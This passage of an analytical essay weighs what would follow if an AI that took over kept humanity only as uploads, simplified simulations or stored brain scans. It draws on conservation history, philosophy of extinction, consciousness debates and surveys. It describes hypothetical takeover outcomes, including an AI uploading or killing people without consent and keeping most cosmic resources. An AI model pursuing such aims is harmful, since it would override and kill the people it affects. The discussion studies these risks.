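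Where land is valuable, people have sometimes kept a species alive in captivity while destroying its habitat. The Alagoas curassow, a large black bird, lived in forest in north-eastern Brazil that landowners cleared for sugar cane. By the end of the 1980s it had vanished from the wild. It survived because a breeder had captured a few birds, though he later crossed some of their descendants with a related species. In 2019 conservationists released three pairs into one of the remaining patches of forest. The curassow fits the cheap-substitute argument better than any seed bank does. However, different people cleared the forest and saved the bird, so this was not a single agent choosing the cheapest way to satisfy one preference.

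Our substitutes are also still poor. Six embryo transfers have produced no northern white rhino calves, and an edited grey wolf is not a dire wolf. People may insist on wild habitat partly because nothing else works. An AI that could make excellent substitutes would face a choice that conservationists have hardly ever had, so we cannot infer from their record how it would choose.

Conservation is also mostly about species rather than individual animals. If BioRescue produced a healthy herd after Najin and Fatu had died, everyone involved would call it a success. Rangers shoot healthy deer to protect a forest and don't consider it a failure of conservation. The conservation record is therefore useful evidence about an AI that cared about humanity as a whole, but weak evidence about one that cared about particular people. Pets are a better comparison for the second kind of AI, since few owners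 would accept a frozen cell sample in exchange for their dog.

Animals also cannot tell us what they think of our plans. In 2021 BioRescue stopped collecting eggs from Najin, a northern white rhino, after an ethical assessment that considered her age and health. Her keepers had to guess at her interests because she could not agree to the procedure or refuse it. People could tell an AI that they did not want to live in a shelter or become uploads, but this would help only if the AI cared what they wanted.

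Conservation has sometimes displaced people despite their objections. In 1991 Uganda turned the Bwindi forest, home to about half of the world's mountain gorillas, into a national park and evicted the Batwa, who had lived there as hunter-gatherers for generations. The gorillas kept the forest even though they, unlike the Batwa, could not explain what they stood to lose.

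## Would a simulated or simplified humanity be a catastrophe?

Suppose an AI satisfies its weak preference about humans without keeping any embodied ones. It could do so in at least four ways:

- Willing uploads: everyone agrees to uploading, and the uploads live well.
- Unwilling uploads: the AI scans everybody without asking, and the uploads live just as well.
- Simplified humans: everyone dies, and the AI runs happy simulated humans with simpler minds than ours.
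- Stored scans: the AI scans everyone's brain, lets their bodies die and never runs the scans.

Two people could agree on every detail of one of these outcomes and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct or anyone had died.

### Kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes three kinds of extinction that AI could cause. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, our species disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

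All four outcomes would be terminal extinction, because an upload does not belong to a biological species. None would be final extinction, since Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including an AI that killed us. Whether they would be normative extinction depends on what you think our successors should be like. Simplified humans might satisfy someone who cares only about happiness, but not someone who thinks our successors should be able to do science.

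Torres's terms have shifted a little. In a discussion of Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal" only when we leave no successors, and "phyletic extinction" when *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species. An AI that edited embodied people slightly in each generation could cause phyletic extinction without killing anybody.

People also disagree about what "humanity" means. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a superintelligence built on Earth fits this definition, so it could kill all of us without causing "human extinction". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants, but only those with at least our moral status. Conscious uploads would probably qualify, but much simpler minds might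 not.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defends a narrower definition, on which humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, humanity would end if uploads replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She accepts that she has to explain why bodies are important. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that they matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, whether or not they matter to the universe. This is a reasonable ground for a human preference, but an AI might not feel the same kinship.

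### Lost lives and lost futures

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct. Uploading willing people would then be no tragedy, provided that uploading does not kill them. Replacing people with simplified humans would involve as many deaths as replacing them with stored scans, and the happiness of the simulated humans would not make those deaths less bad.

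Further-loss views also count what the world loses by our absence, and their supporters disagree about what that is. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible mainly regrets the happy lives that never happen. On this view, enough happy simulated humans could make up for those lives, and even for the eight billion deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler regrets the end of things we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes. Uploads could keep these going, but simplified humans might keep only a few.

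### Existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to the EA Forum's *Human extinction*, his three main types are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent and drastic loss of our potential for desirable development, so an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

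All four outcomes would be existential catastrophes if the AI used the rest of the universe for something worthless, such as paperclips. They might not be if the AI's own civilisation was valuable, because Ord counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity". In the Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines such a civilisation, in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and philosophy, and make art we couldn't understand but which is beautiful in its own way.

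Alexander is still uneasy about being replaced. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. Even if the aliens were conscious and more advanced than we are, he thinks we should stop them if we could, because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AIs as successors if they did not replace us by force. A definition based only on potential does not take into account whether force was used, since the killers' civilisation might have as much potential as their victims' would have had.

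Nesov uses the term "permanent disempowerment" for the milder outcome he expects, in which AIs leave humanity a small but comfortable share of resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, humanity loses the chance to grow to the level of the strongest AIs. Willing uploads fit this description well. Unwilling uploads might fit it too, but Nesov separately lists outcomes in which an AI warps humanity's future in ways that people would reject on reflection, and he gives those a probability of about 1%.

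### Who would have died

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research define death and extinction more precisely than most of the debate does. Under his definition, uploading is death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection, and the person may object to what happens to the upload afterwards as well as to uploading itself. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. It is still extinction if an AI later simulates humans who have no real connection to people now alive, but not if people make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

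By these definitions, unwilling uploading kills only the people who would object to it on reflection. If one person in a million would accept it, 8,000 people would survive and humanity would not be extinct. An estimate of extinction risk could therefore leave out an outcome in which an AI killed 99.9999% of people.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Who has died, by Greenblatt's definition | Permanent disempowerment? |
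|---|---|---|---|
| Willing uploads | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Unwilling uploads | Yes | Everyone who would object on reflection | Yes, or something worse |
| Simplified humans | Yes | Everyone now alive | Only if they count as humanity's future |
| Stored scans | Yes | Everyone | No, because nobody is left |

As his exchange with Christiano showed, Soares uses "death" more broadly, to include people losing their bodies even if an AI later runs backups of their brains. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store us and sell us to aliens a billion years later. He thinks mentioning this covers nearly all the relevant hopes and fears without asking people to consider anything too strange.

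Others in the online debate have argued about whether ordinary people would care about the distinction. One participant thought most reasonable people would find it nitpicking to distinguish "an AI keeps some brain scans and may do cruel things to them" from "everyone dies". Another replied that the difference matters if humans are likely to get a solar system or two and live decent lives there. A third thought the average person would be far more alarmed by scans on a hard drive than by ordinary life under AI surveillance.

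These people were partly talking about different outcomes. Someone can believe both that stored scans are as bad as extinction and that a comfortable life for embodied survivors is much better. Willing uploads are the harder case, because they would live as well as the survivors, but their bodies would be destroyed, which Soares thinks most people would count as death.

### Whether emulations would be conscious

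If emulations have no experiences, uploading people with their consent would leave none of them alive, just as storing their scans would. The volunteers would have unknowingly agreed to die. Greenblatt's rule that consensual uploads are not deaths therefore works only if people understand what they are consenting to.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the danger of a society with more advanced technology and a more complex economy than any today, but without a single being whose welfare matters morally. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever, and he worries that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness.

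Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that an emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, chips replace your neurons one at a time and your behaviour never changes. If you had no experiences by the end, either they vanished all at once when a chip replaced one particular neuron, or they faded while you went on insisting that the sky looked bright blue. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that you would still be conscious.

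One objection is that chips wired together like neurons differ from software on an ordinary computer. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other. If so, a conventional computer could run a perfect emulation of your brain and have almost no experience, although a machine built like a brain might have plenty. Philosophers are divided about artificial minds in general. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

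Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies best to the most detailed emulations, because the chips have to copy everything about a neuron that affects its neighbours. An AI that simulates humans with as little computation as possible would leave out some of this detail, and a chatbot that merely talks like a person has nothing that corresponds to individual neurons. So the stand-ins that take the fewest resources are the ones we have least reason to think are conscious.

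### What simplification removes

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that life in a simulation can be both real and good. A virtual tree is a real object made of data, and a friendship between two people in a virtual world is a real friendship. If he is right, uploads lose little just by living in a computer. But an AI trying to save resources can simplify the people as well as their surroundings.

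In a thought experiment published in 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

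Uploads who share a simulation would escape much of this. They could write real novels and be kind to real people, since nobody has scripted their lives. Chalmers makes a similar point about virtual worlds. But giving someone the feeling of having friends takes fewer resources than also simulating the friends. An AI whose concept of flourishing depended only on how life feels would have good reason to build single-person experience machines.

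In the PhilPapers Survey, about 77% of philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose they were already in one, and nearly half chose to stay. So some of the resistance may come from attachment to the life we already have, much like Cohen's bias towards existing things. Simplified humans would have known no other life, so this attachment would give them no reason to object to theirs, and they might well be content to stay in it.

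Yudkowsky gives a different example, which also appears in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence that shared every human value except our liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. He and Soares don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could probably get novelty right too. They use the example to show that a future could have nearly everything we value and still be terrible.

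A repeated day would also suit an AI that is trying to save resources, because people who forget everything overnight don't need to form lasting memories and never get bored. If you asked one of them at any moment, she would say she was having a wonderful time. Her happiness could be real, unlike the achievements in Nozick's machine, but she would never learn anything or see a child grow up.

Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People would still be *Homo sapiens*, but they could no longer make art, make scientific discoveries or use complex language. She thinks humanity would have ended, because part of what we value about it is what humans can do. The example involves no computers, so someone who would mourn humanity after the virus has a reason to object to simplified humans that doesn't depend on their being digital.

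An AI could also save resources by merging people. Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as our successors if they were clearly separate individuals, but he doubts that separate individuals are the best way to organise an AI society. They might not be the best way to organise simulated humans either, since one mind with many viewpoints might need less computation than billions of complete minds.

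### What the public thinks

YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 British adults about a merger of this kind, in which humanity becomes a single connected mind, ending all crime and conflict but leaving nobody with free will. Apparently 60% thought this would be worse than the present, 11% thought it would be better, and 29% did not know. YouGov told respondents both the main benefit and the main loss, so this is fairly good evidence that people would refuse to give up their independence for peace. But it did not ask them whether a merged humanity would still be humanity.

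There is less evidence about uploading. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, had 128 people spend about 70 minutes on a website about two fictional uploads, which used clips from a television comedy and a video game. Just over half wanted their uploaded mind to go into a physical body, and many others said it depended on the body. Life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice. This is a problem for an AI that hopes people will volunteer, because a virtual world would probably take fewer resources than a new body for everyone.

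Thornton and colleagues also found that people had become more favourable towards uploading over the previous few years, and that more of them would do it if their body was dying. That condition makes the results hard to apply to an AI takeover, because someone who would accept uploading on their deathbed might still object to an AI uploading them at 30.

Cryonics is another imperfect comparison, since it also involves storing people in the hope of reviving them. In YouGov's *One in eight Britons are willing to be cryogenically frozen* (2018), 48% of those who expected scientists to revive people who are already frozen were willing to be frozen themselves, compared with 6% of those who believed the technology had not worked yet. Much of the reluctance may come from doubt that cryonics works, although people who like the idea may also be quicker to believe in it.

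Nobody knows how the public would view digital minds if they existed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to assume that the first one arrives by 2040 and to predict public opinion ten years later. Their median guess was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist. The other 40% would doubt it or have no opinion, and would presumably see little difference between a world of uploads and an empty one.

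Surveys about extinction suggest that most people care more about the deaths than about the lost future. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) reports that most people say the opposite, citing a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. If people judged the four outcomes the same way, they would probably think simplified humans nearly as bad as stored scans, since everyone now alive dies in both.

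### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Emulations either have experiences or they don't, though there may never be a test that convinces everyone. A good survey could measure how many people would object to uploading and whether ordinary people distinguish brain scans from extinction, but it would capture only their present opinions.

Other disagreements would remain whatever the evidence showed. Even if everyone became certain that uploads were conscious and lived well, Finneron-Burns would still say that humanity had ended, and Bostrom that a change of species need not be a catastrophe. People persuaded by Nozick would still want contact with a deeper reality, and someone who cared only about happiness would still have no complaint about the repeated day.

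Whether an upload is the same person may belong to either group. If there is a hidden fact about personal identity, people who call uploading death could be wrong. If Parfit is right that there is sometimes no such fact, they are expressing a view about what they want to preserve.

A survey could test whether people oppose uploading because of factual doubts or because of their values. It would tell one group to assume that uploads are conscious and are the same people as the originals. If that group rated voluntary uploading nearly as highly as ordinary survival, most of the opposition would come from factual doubts. If they still preferred to keep their bodies, the opposition would come from their values.

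### The resources that even willing uploads would lose

Willing uploads are the best of the four outcomes, but they would still have only a tiny share of the reachable resources, such as a trillionth, and the AI would keep the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares think losing all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people in the remaining "terrarium" were happy.

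A trillionth could still be enormous for the people who received it. If eight billion uploads shared a trillionth of all the starlight within reach, each would have more than 1% of the Sun's output. They might get far less, because the delay while the AI scanned them could use up most of the trillionth. Nesov adds that a small share would eventually limit how long people could live, once the stars had burned out and resources ran low.

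Nesov therefore thinks humanity should wait, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years, before starting an intelligence explosion. At Ord's rate of loss, a 1,000-year delay would put about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies beyond our reach. To someone who cares about the whole future, that loss is tiny compared with even a small chance of losing nearly everything. The delay is much harder to accept for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because they would all die of old age before it ended unless medicine improved a great deal without superintelligence.

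Another disagreement about values is over how much the lost galaxies matter. One participant in the online debate thought losing all but one part in 10²³ of our resources was extremely close to losing everything. Another felt very differently when imagining all the stars exploding than when imagining the Earth exploding, and was not confident enough about morality to dismiss the difference.
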